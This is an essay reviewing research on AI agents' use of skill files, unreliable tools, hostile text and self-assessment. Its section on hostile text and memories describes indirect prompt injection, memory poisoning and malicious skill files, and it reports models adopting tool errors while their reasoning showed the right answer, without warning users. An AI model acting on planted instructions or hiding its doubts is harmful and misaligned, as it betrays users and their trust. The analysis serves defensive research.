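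Agents can write useful files if they have successful runs to learn from. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, had files written from five earlier runs, varying how many of the five had succeeded. They tested the files with two agents on three sets of tasks, giving six settings. In all six, agents did better with files from five successes than with no prior experience, and worse with files from five failures. In one setting, the agent succeeded 59% of the time on its own, 75% with a file from successes and 52% with a file from failures. The test tasks were matched to the earlier runs, so part of the gain may come from remembering a solution.

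The same researchers also classified how skill files changed the agents' behavior. In 65.7% of cases with a file, it mainly kept the agent to a reliable sequence of steps, while in only 4.5% it mainly supplied missing knowledge. That fits the poor results of files written in advance, since an agent that has never seen a procedure work can write down plausible steps but has no evidence that they are reliable.

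### Files that change little or override the task

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Skills-Bench*, started with 98 public skill files for software engineering and wrote ten tasks for each, based on what the file claimed to help with. Four configurations attempted each task once with the file and once without, which gave 3,920 pairs of runs. Each run's score was the share of automatic checks that its result passed.

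The average score rose from 76.6% to 76.9%. In a statistical test on each file's ten tasks, four files helped, two did harm, and 92 had no detectable effect. At the 5% threshold that Han and colleagues used, we would expect about five of 98 useless files to show an effect by chance, so some of the six results may be due to chance. But ten tasks are too few to detect small effects, so some of the 92 files may make a real difference.

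The contrast with *SkillsBench* is smaller than it looks, because Li and colleagues kept tasks on which skill files mattered, while Han and colleagues kept whatever tasks their files led to. Han and colleagues' agents also scored more than 75% without help, which left less room for improvement. But many files made almost no difference even where the agents were doing badly, so the high scores don't fully explain the small gains.

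The largest gain came from a file about Viper, a library for managing a program's settings. The agent used the library in all 40 runs with the file, but in only 20 without it. In the rest, it often built its own substitute, which passed the agent's tests but failed the official checks. With the file, the average score rose from 59.6% to 77.3%.

Another file greatly helped one configuration but barely helped the other three. It led the agent to install a project's testing tools and run its tests. The first configuration did this on four of the ten tasks without the file and on all ten with it, which raised its score by 41 points. The other three already did it on nine or ten tasks without the file. A file's value therefore depends on what the agent would have done otherwise. To decide whether to follow a file, an agent has to compare it with its own default, but it usually sees the result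 of only one of them.

In the most instructive failure, the skill file contained templates for automated workflows on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The task asked for four files in a folder called ci, but the first line of the matching template gave a different folder, the one where GitHub normally runs workflows. The agent used the right folder and passed all 16 checks when it didn't have the skill file, but with the file it put everything in the template's folder and failed 14 of them.

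In 118 pairs of runs, the score with the file was at least 50 points lower than the score without it. In 39 of those pairs, the official checks found that the run with the file had left out the required output or put it in the wrong place, which never happened in the matching run without the file. Han and colleagues had told the agent to load the file each time, so nobody had judged whether it was needed. But the agent could see the correct folder in the task's instructions. It copied the template's folder instead because the template resembled the task so closely.

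### Files that the agent has to find

In ordinary use, nobody gives a model the right skill files in advance. Liu and colleagues collected about 34,000 public skill files and tested three models on 84 of the *SkillsBench* tasks under increasingly realistic conditions.

| Files available | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated files, with an order to load them | 55.4% | 38.5% | 41.2% |
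| Curated files, to load or ignore | 51.2% | 38.9% | 31.6% |
| Search of a collection that includes the curated files | 40.1% | 33.5% | 26.7% |
| Search of a collection without them | 38.4% | 19.8% | 19.7% |
| None | 35.4% | 21.8% | 20.5% |

Claude did worse with each additional choice it had to make. When it could load or ignore the curated files, it loaded all of them in only 49% of runs. When irrelevant files were added, this fell to 31%, and the pass rate fell to 43.5%. Searching made the task harder still, because even the best search method put only about two thirds of the curated files in its first five results.

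When the collection contained only general files, the other two models scored slightly lower than they had with no files. Liu and colleagues conclude that irrelevant files mislead weaker models. This is plausible, but the differences are about five and two runs out of 252, which could easily be chance. Claude loaded a file in only 16% of runs here and stayed 3 points above its baseline. It may have missed some useful advice by ignoring files, but it also avoided much useless advice.

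Jiang and colleagues found less harm from a large collection. As the number of files to choose from grew from 5 to 100, the intended files fell from 29.6% to 3.3% of those opened, but agents completed about as many tasks. Agents can evidently complete tasks with a related file or with none, and finding the right file didn't guarantee success.

### How a relevant file causes failure

Average scores don't explain what a file did wrong. For that, Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, compared pairs of runs that differed only in the skill file. They used earlier versions of *SkillsBench* and *SWE-Skills-Bench*, with up to five more public files per task whose descriptions closely resembled that of the curated file. The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 throughout. They counted a failure against a file if the agent failed with it but succeeded with no file or a different one,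 and then inspected each case by hand. This left 125 failures:

| What went wrong | Cases |
|---|---|
| A wrong method, value or format for something the task required | 46 |
| Something that the task required was missing | 36 |
| Output in the wrong place | 24 |
| Software that didn't work, or differed from what the final tests used | 13 |
| Too much procedure to finish in time | 4 |
| A file that the agent should not have applied to the task | 2 |

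In one case from the first group, the task was to calculate a country's net exports as a percentage of its output. The agent calculated a plain ratio instead, so every value was a hundred times too small. In a case from the second group, the task required several adjustable settings, including the choice of model. The file's example showed every setting except the choice of model, and the agent left that setting out. Both mistakes are easy to make when an example covers almost all of the task.

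The main fault was that the file didn't suit the task in only 2 of the 125 cases. The number is low partly because Dong and colleagues had filtered out files with dissimilar descriptions, and the agent was free to ignore the rest. Still, it shows that a suitable topic offers little protection, because an agent that judged files by their descriptions would have accepted nearly all the files in these cases.

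Of the 125 cases, the 38 in which the agent succeeded with no file are stronger evidence that the files did harm. In the other 87, the successful run used a different file, so the agent might have failed without one. The cases also don't show how often files do harm, because Dong and colleagues set out to collect failures.

In another 182 cases, the agent succeeded but needed both more text and more time than in the comparison run, and more than twice as much of at least one. The most common cause, with 67 cases, was repeated testing and checking that the file had encouraged. Some of that checking may be worthwhile. Every run in this group succeeded, so the count leaves out any task that the extra checks saved from failure.

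### What the agent could have noticed

The authors of these files presumably meant to help, unlike people who plant malicious files or false memories. An agent would gain little by looking for bad intent here. To avoid the failures, it would have needed different kinds of evidence:

| Failure | What could have revealed it |
|---|---|
| Workflows in the template's folder (Han and colleagues) | Rereading the task |
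| A ratio instead of a percentage (Dong and colleagues) | Rereading the task |
| Code that worked only with a newly installed library (Dong and colleagues) | Knowing which copy of the library the final tests would use |
| A mass wrong by three orders of magnitude (Li and colleagues) | A rough idea of what the object should weigh |
| An unnecessary step in a stored rule (the invented checkout case) | Trying the task without the step |

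Catching the first two failures requires no special knowledge, since the task and the plan were both in the agent's context and conflicted. A reminder that the task's own instructions come first might prevent many such failures, though none of these researchers tested one. The library failure is harder to catch. The agent's code passed its test, but the agent had run the test against a newer version of the library that it had installed, not the project's own copy. Catching the mass calculation failure required knowledge that was in neither the task nor the file. In the checkout case, an agent couldn't find the problem by reading alone, because every record fits the rule.

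People who write skill files could make mismatches easier to see by stating when a procedure applies, as Li and colleagues recommend. An agent can also discover mismatches by trying the task. Liu and colleagues had agents attempt each task before committing to the files they had found. The agent judged its own attempt without access to the official tests, decided which files had helped and which had misled it, and combined the useful parts into a new file for that task. It then started again with the new file.

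Rewriting the files after a trial run raised Claude's pass rate from 40.1% to 48.2% when the collection included the curated files, most of the way to the 51.2% it reached when it received them directly. On separate command-line tasks that had no curated files, Claude passed 57.7% without files, 61.4% with files it had found, and 65.5% after rewriting them. The method did little for Claude when the collection lacked good files for the task, and it always requires an extra attempt. It also lowered Kimi's pass rate from 33.5% to 26.7% in the first setting, perhaps because Kimi misjudged which files had helped. A trial run gives an agent evidence about a plan that it couldn't get by reading, but the agent still has to recognise a bad result.

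## Relying on tools and sources that may be wrong or hostile

A search engine or another model, unlike a skill file, often gives an agent only an answer, with little to judge it by. To test how well agents handle this, researchers have deliberately given them wrong answers.

### Wrong answers that look right

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 language models on three kinds of task: answering 418 factual questions with web search, summarizing documents with the help of a sub-agent (a second language model that reads them), and solving 300 arithmetic problems by running code. The researchers took a correct result for each tool and changed only the part that mattered.

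The errors in the main test were plausible. For a question about the current German chancellor, the search results named Olaf Scholz, a former one. Each of the sub-agent's summaries had a false claim in place of a main point. For code, the researchers multiplied or divided every number in the output by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and in half of the problems they also reversed each number's sign.

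The adoption rate is the share of runs in which the agent's final answer contains the false content, counting only runs where that content reached the agent. The override rate is the same share, counting only items the model gets right without the tool in at least two of three attempts. It therefore measures how often a wrong result replaces a correct answer the model could have given.

| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
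|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Models varied widely around these averages. With the code executor, the override rate was 4.7% for Muse Glimmer and 60.2% for GPT-5.4-nano, although both solved about 93% of the problems without help. Some models were misled even about settled facts. All 14 knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II after reading the altered search results.

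Agents adopted cruder errors less often. When the search results gave the answer to an unrelated question, such as "11" for the name of the chancellor, agents adopted it 12.6% of the time, compared with 36.9% for invented names and absurd numbers. An invented name is the right kind of answer, so the models seem better at checking an answer's form than its truth. The arithmetic results also fit this pattern. On problems they could solve alone, models adopted about half of the wrong numbers that had the right sign, well above the overall override rate.

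Yang and colleagues also gave 90 of the search questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. These models adopted the plausible error 49% to 59% of the time, with override rates of 33% to 40%. They did better than the average of the original 14 models, but the samples are small, and the 95% interval for Claude Sonnet 5's override rate runs from 14% to 55%.

Tool errors reduced accuracy more when a task combined tools. In one set of problems, six models had to look up a fact and then use it in a calculation. They got about 98% right when both tools returned correct results, but only 20% to 26% when both were wrong.

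### Doubts that the user never hears

In many runs, a model adopted a wrong result despite seeing a problem with it. Two of the models, both reasoning versions of Qwen3, show their full reasoning. When they adopted a wrong number from the code executor, the correct number appeared in that reasoning 73% of the time for the smaller model and 64% for the larger one. The smaller model never warned the user, and the larger one did so in 7% of these runs.

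Across the search and code tests, only 4.2% of the answers that contained false content came with a warning, or 1.5% excluding Muse Glimmer, so a user who read only the final answers would have had almost no sign that anything was wrong.

Models may accept a wrong result partly because it comes from a tool. Six models adopted 40.2% of the wrong numbers when they came from the code executor, but only 1.8% when the user supplied the same output in the prompt. The prompt for the tool version also told the models to use the executor, so they may have thought they were supposed to report its number. With search results and summaries, it made little difference whether the content came from a tool or from the user, perhaps because the models had less knowledge of their own to compare it with.

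### Partial remedies

Yang and colleagues tried three additions to the prompt on six models. The table shows how often the models adopted plausible errors. It also gives their accuracy on correct results, in brackets, because an agent that distrusted everything would adopt no errors but would still be useless.

| Added instruction | Search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% (94.2%) | 39.0% (68.1%) | 40.2% (99.8%) |
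| Compare results with your own knowledge | 67.6% (90.9%) | 29.3% (63.7%) | 31.2% (100.0%) |
| Verify conflicting results with more tool calls | 70.0% (94.2%) | 35.2% (69.9%) | 30.4% (99.9%) |
| Report conflicts and explain the answer | 72.0% (93.3%) | 38.0% (66.4%) | 38.6% (99.9%) |

The instruction to verify was the best compromise, because it reduced adoption of wrong results without making the models reject good ones. The gains were modest, but this test may understate what verification can do. The tools repeated the same error however often the agent called them, so an agent that searched again found more support for the wrong answer. A second, independent tool would have given it another answer to compare with the first.

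Labels that rated a search result's reliability helped a little. A "Low" label, combined with an instruction to take it into account, cut the models' adoption of errors from 75.4% to 70.3%, while a "High" label with the same instruction left it at 74.9%. The models adopted errors labelled as coming from Wikipedia (72.4%) about as often as those labelled as posts on X (71.1%).

Further training did no better. Training on pairs of responses, with the one that resisted the error marked as preferable, lowered adoption of errors in all three models tested, but by at most 4.7 percentage points. Rewarding correct answers raised it in two of the three. On-policy distillation, which helped imitators learn from their own mistakes in other settings, made a fourth model adopt more errors and reduced its accuracy when the results it received were correct.

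The models' internal activity contained more information than their answers did. In three models, a simple classifier reading this activity just after the code executor's first result could distinguish correct from altered output almost perfectly. The researchers then pushed the activity in the direction associated with altered output. A small push made one model adopt fewer errors and answer more accurately, but the other two gained little accuracy. A strong push made all three worse, even when the tool was right.

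### Failures without an error message

In a long task, an agent has to notice a bad result while it is busy with something else. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested this with six models on 24 simulated jobs, such as booking travel and managing files. In most of the 1,920 runs, the researcher made one tool call fail. Sometimes the agent got an explicit error because the tool timed out, had disappeared or no longer accepted one of its settings. In other runs, the call appeared to succeed but returned a wrong value of the right type, such as a number 20% to 60% off.

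Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an explicit error, 58.8% of runs with a plausible wrong value and 26.8% of runs where nothing was wrong. If agents object to about a quarter of results regardless of content, they noticed only (58.8 − 26.8)/(100 − 26.8), or about 44%, of the wrong values. They reacted to error messages in nearly the same way whether they needed to retry, rephrase the call or find another tool. Kraishan concludes that agents respond more to the error message than to the content of a result.

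Kraishan found that reasoning models treated results as problems less often than similar models without extended reasoning, by 9.3 percentage points, but changed their next action more often. This seems to conflict with Yang and colleagues' finding that Qwen models adopted fewer plausible errors when they reasoned first. However, Kraishan counted only what agents wrote after the result, so an agent that noticed a problem but didn't mention it counted as missing it. The reasoning models may have mentioned fewer of the problems they noticed, as well as noticing fewer.

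Kraishan also tried telling agents to check briefly, after every call, whether the result was what they expected. The share of wrong values they treated as problems went from 60.6% to 59.6%. The test covered only two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, so it doesn't show that such instructions never work. But rereading a number gives an agent no new evidence, whereas another tool call might.

### When it is right to believe the tool

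Agents have tools because they don't know everything, so a high rate of adopting a tool's answers is not in itself a sign of bad judgment. A sensible policy can even lead an agent to override a correct answer.

Suppose a search tool is right 95% of the time, a model alone is right 55% of the time, and their errors are independent. The tool is right and the model wrong in 0.95 × 0.45, or about 43%, of cases. The model is right and the tool wrong in 0.55 × 0.05, or about 3%. If the model can't tell these two situations apart, it does best by going with the tool whenever they disagree. Under these assumptions, deferring is better whenever the tool is more accurate than the model.

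A model does better if it knows which of its answers to trust. The models showed some sign of this, since they adopted 60% of errors about facts that never change and 77% of errors about fast-changing ones. But on questions they could answer correctly, errors overrode their answers about equally often for both kinds of fact.

Some override rates also include lucky guesses. In a further test by Yang and colleagues, a sub-agent reported on a long document that the model couldn't read, and the model then answered a four-choice question. The override rate was 91.9%. Without the report, the models were right only 40% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. A model with so little information has good reason to believe the report, unlike a model that adopts "11" as the name of a chancellor.

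Real tools may be much less reliable than the one in the example. In *ToolGate*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that answered questions about images using tools that could, for example, read text or detect objects. They asked the agent for its best answer just before and after each of 15,782 tool calls. The tool's result changed a wrong answer to a right one in 11.8% of calls and a right answer to a wrong one in 9.9%. The other 78.3% did not affect whether the answer was right. Some of those calls may have helped later, but the immediate net gain was only about two right answers per hundred calls.

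When an agent had been right and a tool gave a wrong result, the agent changed to a wrong answer 13.9% of the time. The figure is rough because two rounds of automatic labelling disagreed on many cases. It is still far below the 56.4% for search, perhaps because nobody had designed these errors to be convincing. The same researchers built a small controller that decides whether each call is worth making before the agent sees any output. It cut calls from 2.73 to 1.02 per question without lowering average accuracy, so an agent can sometimes avoid a misleading result by not making the call.

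The risk depends on how often tools are wrong as well as how often agents adopt their errors. If a search tool makes plausible errors 5% of the time and agents adopt 68% of them, about 3% of answers will be wrong for this reason. That may be acceptable when errors are accidental. But the estimate isn't useful when someone can choose when the tool is wrong and what the error is.

### Hostile text, memories and skill files

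An indirect prompt injection is an instruction that an outsider hides in something an agent will read, such as an email or a web page. The agent's language model receives the user's request and the outsider's text in the same input, so it may treat the outsider's instruction as part of the request.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to mislead 13 models. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the final reply. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

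Participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, so a single real-world attempt would probably succeed less often. But attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt independently has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is about 39%.

Newer models resist prompt injection better than older ones. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports figures from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. In Anthropic's browser software, no attack succeeded in 129 test scenarios. On a more general test by the security company Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Anthropic has since described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model on an external test of this kind.

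Even if the 129 trials were a random sample of attacks, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. Real attackers look for whatever the tests left out, and Anthropic notes that human testers consistently find more inventive attacks than automated systems. Progress at one company also doesn't protect users of other models. In *INFUSE*, a benchmark published in October 2026 that covers both old and recent models, attacks compromised an average of 19.6% of runs. Models also became less useful, with GPT-4o-mini, an older model, completing 62.6% of tasks under attack, down from 77.5% without attacks.

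A hostile instruction can do more harm if the agent stores it. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested five memory systems by adding hostile text once to something an agent read, then letting the agent continue with ordinary tasks. Depending on the system, the agent carried out the attacker's aim in at least one later task in 15% to 46% of runs. Sometimes it then recorded what it had done, adding memory entries that supported the instruction. Rules that an agent writes for itself can gather false support in much the same way, but here an attacker planted the original instruction.

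Fuller memories gave some protection. When the agent's memory already held about 50 harmless conversations, the attack influenced at most 5.3% of later tasks. It still succeeded at least once in 45% of runs with the most vulnerable system, but never with the least vulnerable one.

Checking memories one at a time can also miss an attack. *MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents and found that poisoned memories moved their answers toward the attacker's target in 55% to 67% of cases. In some of these attacks, each record was plausible by itself and did harm only when the agent retrieved it with others.

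Skill files give an attacker a more direct route, since an agent loads them to follow their instructions. Estimates of how many are malicious vary widely. According to *SKILLLITE* (2026), Cisco reported in March 2026 that one campaign had planted over 800 malicious files in the ClawHub registry, about 20% of its contents. A wider study confirmed only 157 malicious files among 98,380, or 0.16%. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) covers 134,934 files from three marketplaces and reports 82 that hid harmful behavior inside apparently useful functions. These studies used different definitions and standards of proof, but the risk also clearly depends on where an agent gets its files.

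### When plausibility stops being evidence

An agent can often spot an honest mistake by noticing that the claim contradicts another source, has the wrong sign or leads to an absurd result. Suppose 90% of true claims look plausible to the agent, but only 30% of honest mistakes do. Plausibility is then useful evidence, because true claims are three times as likely as honest mistakes to look plausible.

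A hostile author can revise a false claim until it looks as plausible as a true one. If 90% of true claims pass an agent's plausibility check and 90% of the revised false claims do too, the check no longer helps the agent tell them apart, however carefully the agent applies it. If the author can see or guess the criteria, making them stricter may only lead the author to revise more carefully.

In *MemoryDojo*, a language model repeatedly rewrote the hostile text and tested the new versions. This raised the share of runs with at least one affected task from 15–46% to 30–71%. With three of the five memory systems, the rewritten text did less harm than the original in the session where the agent first read it, so anyone who watched only that session might have thought the agent was safer.

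Malicious skill files also exploit the purpose of the task. *MalSkillBench* (2026) explains that the agent is already doing something for a user when it reads the file, so an attacker can pass off a harmful step as ordinary preparation. Sometimes the text alone doesn't show whether an instruction is hostile. Of the 71 hostile instructions in *Skill-Inject* (2026), 41 could be legitimate in another setting. For example, sending a copy of a report to an outside address may be correct if the address belongs to the company's accountant, but theft if it belongs to a stranger. The agent has to find out who owns the address, however well it understands the instruction.

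### Ignoring arguments one cannot judge

Scott Alexander's essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* draws a more general conclusion from this problem. As a young man, Alexander read Immanuel Velikovsky's unorthodox history of the ancient world and found it obviously correct. He then found the rebuttals obviously correct too, then the replies to the rebuttals, and so on. Reading other fringe historians finally helped. Their theories were about as convincing as Velikovsky's but contradicted one another, so most of them had to be false.

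Alexander concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones in ancient history. He decided to accept what professors of archaeology believe and to ignore arguments against it, even those he couldn't answer. He calls this attitude epistemic learned helplessness and defends it with Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a claim after new evidence. If the evidence is that an argument for the claim convinced you, the rule is:

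odds after the argument = odds before × P(convinced if the claim is true) / P(convinced if the claim is false)

A claim with a prior probability of 1% has odds of 1 to 99. If an argument is equally likely to convince you whether the claim is true or false, the probability stays at 1% after it convinces you. If the argument is three times as likely to convince you when the claim is true, the odds become 3 to 99, a probability of about 2.9%. It would have to be 99 times as likely to convince you when the claim is true to raise the probability to 50%. A convincing argument for a very improbable claim should therefore usually leave you thinking the claim is improbable.

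The ratio depends on the listener as well as the argument. An archaeologist might find Velikovsky's case much weaker than a true one, and so could learn something from how convincing an argument was. The ratio can also be less than 1 if people with false claims work harder on their arguments. With a ratio of one third, the probability would fall from 1% to about 0.3%. Readers discussing the essay on LessWrong, an online forum, also pointed out that weak arguments for unorthodox views rarely spread, so the ones we hear tend to be impressive whether or not the views are true.

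This attitude gives an agent some defence against hostile text. If a web page contains an excellent argument for sending the user's files to a stranger, the agent can ignore it without finding the flaw. The user was unlikely to want this in the first place, and anyone who planted the instruction would also have supplied a good argument.

The main objection is that someone who applied this attitude everywhere would never learn anything from an argument. With the ratio fixed at 1, a belief that starts at 1% stays there however strong the case for it is. An agent that treated search results this way would answer every question from memory, and the 14 models in the search tests were right only 55% of the time when they did that. The attitude also relies on other people not sharing it. Alexander can defer to archaeologists because they evaluate arguments, and if they all deferred to one another,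 nobody would correct their mistakes.

Alexander accepts much of this. He applies the attitude mainly to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and trusts his own reasoning in most other cases. He also says that people without the attitude are more likely to become terrorists or cranks, but that only they can discover that something basic is wrong. Some of the LessWrong readers wanted a narrower rule. One argued that people should believe an argument only if they understand it, not merely because they can't answer it. Another objected that people can learn to tell good arguments from bad, so ignorance of a subject is a reason to improve rather than to stop listening. Both replies assume that people can tell whether they have understood an argument, but Alexander mistakenly thought he had understood Velikovsky's.

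His way of finding out that he was gullible also works for agents. A developer can give an agent arguments for both true and false claims and compare how often each kind persuades it. In search tests by Yang, Song and colleagues, six models with no extra instruction gave the right answer 94.2% of the time when the search results were correct, and the wrong one 75.4% of the time when the results contained a plausible error. By a rough calculation, the ratio is only about 1.25, so when one of these models accepted a search result, that was very weak evidence that the result was true. For the code executor, the ratio was about 2.5. These ratios apply only to the kinds of error tested, and a hostile author would look for a kind that the developer had not tried.

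## Whether an agent can tell when a task is beyond its judgment

The strict rule, never to act on a strategy one cannot evaluate, works only if the agent can tell which strategies those are. That may take the very knowledge the agent lacks. In the invented checkout case, an engineer who has never heard that the pricing service uses the temporary data has no reason to suspect that they are missing something.

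Researchers mostly study whether an agent can predict its own success at a task, a related question that is easier to score. An agent may succeed by following a sound plan it doesn't understand, so predicting success is not the same as recognizing when a plan is beyond its judgment. But an agent that can't foresee its failures probably can't recognize that either.

### Calibration and discrimination

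A system can be good at predicting its own success in two ways. It is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate, so that it completes about 70% of the tasks it gives a 70% chance of completing. It discriminates well if it is more confident about the tasks it will complete than about those it will fail.

Suppose two agents each face 100 tasks and will complete 50 of them.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
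|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the 50 tasks it will complete | 50% | 95% |
| Confidence on the 50 tasks it will fail | 50% | 90% |
| Calibration error | 0 points | 47.5 points |
| Discrimination (AUROC) | 0.5 | 1.0 |

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) defines calibration error in the usual way, as the average gap between stated confidence and actual success. Agent B's gap is 5 points on the first group and 90 on the second. AUROC, the standard measure of discrimination, is the chance that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half, so guessing scores 0.5.

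If both agents follow the rule "act only when at least 80% sure", A never acts and B always does. Anyone who has seen B's results can fix its problem by raising the cutoff to 93%, but no cutoff helps A. Discrimination therefore matters more where an agent has a track record, but on an unfamiliar kind of plan nobody has the results needed to correct the agent's confidence.

The right cutoff also depends on the stakes, as it does in a test that penalizes wrong answers. If success gains 1 and failure loses c, the cutoff is c/(1 + c), or 90% when c is 9. Overconfidence does more harm when failure loses more. With c at 9, an agent that believes it has a 95% chance of success, but really has a 60% chance, would go ahead and lose 0.4 × 9 − 0.6 = 3 on average.

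### Estimates before and during the work

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports three experiments on this question. In the first, models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting it. Every model was overconfident, though most were better than chance at telling the tasks they could solve from those they couldn't. Among the Claude models, the more capable ones were less overconfident, but the Llama and GPT families showed no such trend.

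In the second experiment, a model received nine job offers one at a time, earned $1 for each success and lost $1 for each failure, and could see how its earlier jobs had gone. It was capable of half the jobs on average, so accepting every offer would earn nothing, while accepting only the jobs it could do would earn 50 cents per offer. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the offers, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behavior and made almost no profit. No model's average estimate of its chance of success fell to the correct 50%, however much experience it had.

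The models that learned to make money did so mostly by declining more jobs, and became only slightly better at telling which jobs they could do. They could already rank jobs with some skill, and a stricter cutoff for accepting jobs made that ranking useful, as with Agent B.

Barkan and colleagues also checked whether the models' choices followed from their estimates. For each model, they looked for a confidence level above which it accepted jobs and below which it declined them, and these cutoffs predicted nearly all the decisions. The choices were roughly what a rational but somewhat cautious person would make with the same beliefs, so the models' mistakes came from inaccurate estimates.

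In the third experiment, ten models worked on real software bugs with up to 70 tool calls each, and each model gave a new estimate of its chance of success after every call. All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about the task. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on bugs they would fix and more slowly on bugs they wouldn't. They therefore got better at telling the two apart at first, but ended up worse at it than when they started, as their confidence on the bugs they wouldn't fix caught up. Most of the OpenAI models got better at telling the two apart. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

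Completing steps seems to raise some models' confidence whether or not the steps bring them closer to the goal. This is a bad sign for an agent partway through a borrowed plan, because the plan gives it many steps to complete.

People may not do much better. Barkan and colleagues did not compare models with people, but *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), cites small studies in which language models were better than people at telling their own right answers from their wrong ones. It also cites evidence that models, unlike people, struggle to adjust their confidence after seeing how they performed.

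### Estimates after the work is done

A finished solution should be easier to assess than one that doesn't exist yet. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this on 100 difficult software tasks in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. One copy of a model wrote the code, and other copies estimated the chance that the code would work. Some saw only the task and the existing software, some reviewed the finished code, and some reviewed it with instructions to look for bugs first.

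| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after a search for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after ordinary review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after a search for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

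All three models were slightly worse at telling their successes from their failures after seeing the finished code. With 100 tasks, each difference could be due to chance, and two of the three average estimates moved closer to the truth. So the results only suggest that seeing a finished solution makes self-assessment worse, but it is fairly clear that it didn't help much.

Seeing a proposed solution could make a model's judgment worse. In one case, a model had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before starting, it estimated a 45% chance of success, because the code would need an exact internal name that it had no way to look up. Another copy of the model, reviewing code that used a plausible name, estimated 82%. The code failed. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible solution draws attention away from what made the task difficult. An agent that retrieves a plan is in much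 the same position as the reviewer, because it sees a finished answer before thinking about the difficulties.

All three models were best calibrated when they searched for bugs. Among estimates for code that failed, the share that gave a 70% or higher chance of success fell from 72% to 45%. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave a one-line fix an 85% chance of success, while the bug-hunting reviewer noticed that a later step would drop the new information and gave it 25%.

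For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the search lowered confidence by about 11 points on code that worked and 12 on code that didn't, so it didn't make the model better at telling them apart. The search cut the model's calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30, while a standard statistical correction of its ordinary estimates would have cut it to 0.01. But the corrected estimates would still distinguish working code from failing code little better than chance, so the model would become a real version of Agent A. Gemini's confidence fell by 18 points on code that failed and 5 on code that worked, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8. This suggests that the search helped these two models tell failing code from working code, though the samples are too small to be sure.

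Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates partway through. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, whereas Barkan and colleagues saw confidence rise in Claude models. This may be because Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate copy and prompted it to consider signs of confusion. Neither change was useful. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, Claude's confidence fell at least as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed.

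Training can improve self-assessment a good deal. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), rewarding an agent in a simulated web shop for good predictions of its own failure raised its AUROC from 0.518 to 0.795 on new tasks and cut its calibration error from 0.452 to 0.146. But the new tasks came from the same shop. A borrowed strategy is most dangerous in situations unlike those in training, where the agent's self-assessment may be as unreliable as its other skills.

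### Whether judging is easier than producing

The best argument for optimism is that an agent may be able to judge a plan it couldn't have written. Checking a completed crossword is easier than solving it, and many defences of AI oversight depend on the same difference, which researchers call the generation–verification gap.

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, tested whether models are better at checking difficult mathematics than at writing it. They collected 200 solutions to recent competition problems from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and human experts graded all 1,860 steps. Each model then graded its own solutions. On nearly every problem, the model graded a larger share of the steps correctly than it had written correctly. Pandit and colleagues suggest that checkers may not need to be as capable as the models they check.

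That result is weaker than it seems. If 58% of the steps are right, a checker that approved every step without reading it would agree with the experts 58% of the time, which is also the solver's own score. To beat that score, a model only has to flag more wrong steps than right ones.

Pandit and colleagues tested 29 checkers on the full set and found that the weaker ones approved nearly everything. Judging from their published scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught about 79% of the wrong steps, Claude Sonnet 4 about 44%, and GPT-4.1 only 14%. The checkers ranked in roughly the same order as they do at solving hard problems, so checking a solution may require some ability to solve the problem. These models date from 2025, and newer ones would no doubt score higher on the same problems, but an agent can always be given a plan from a source much more capable than itself.

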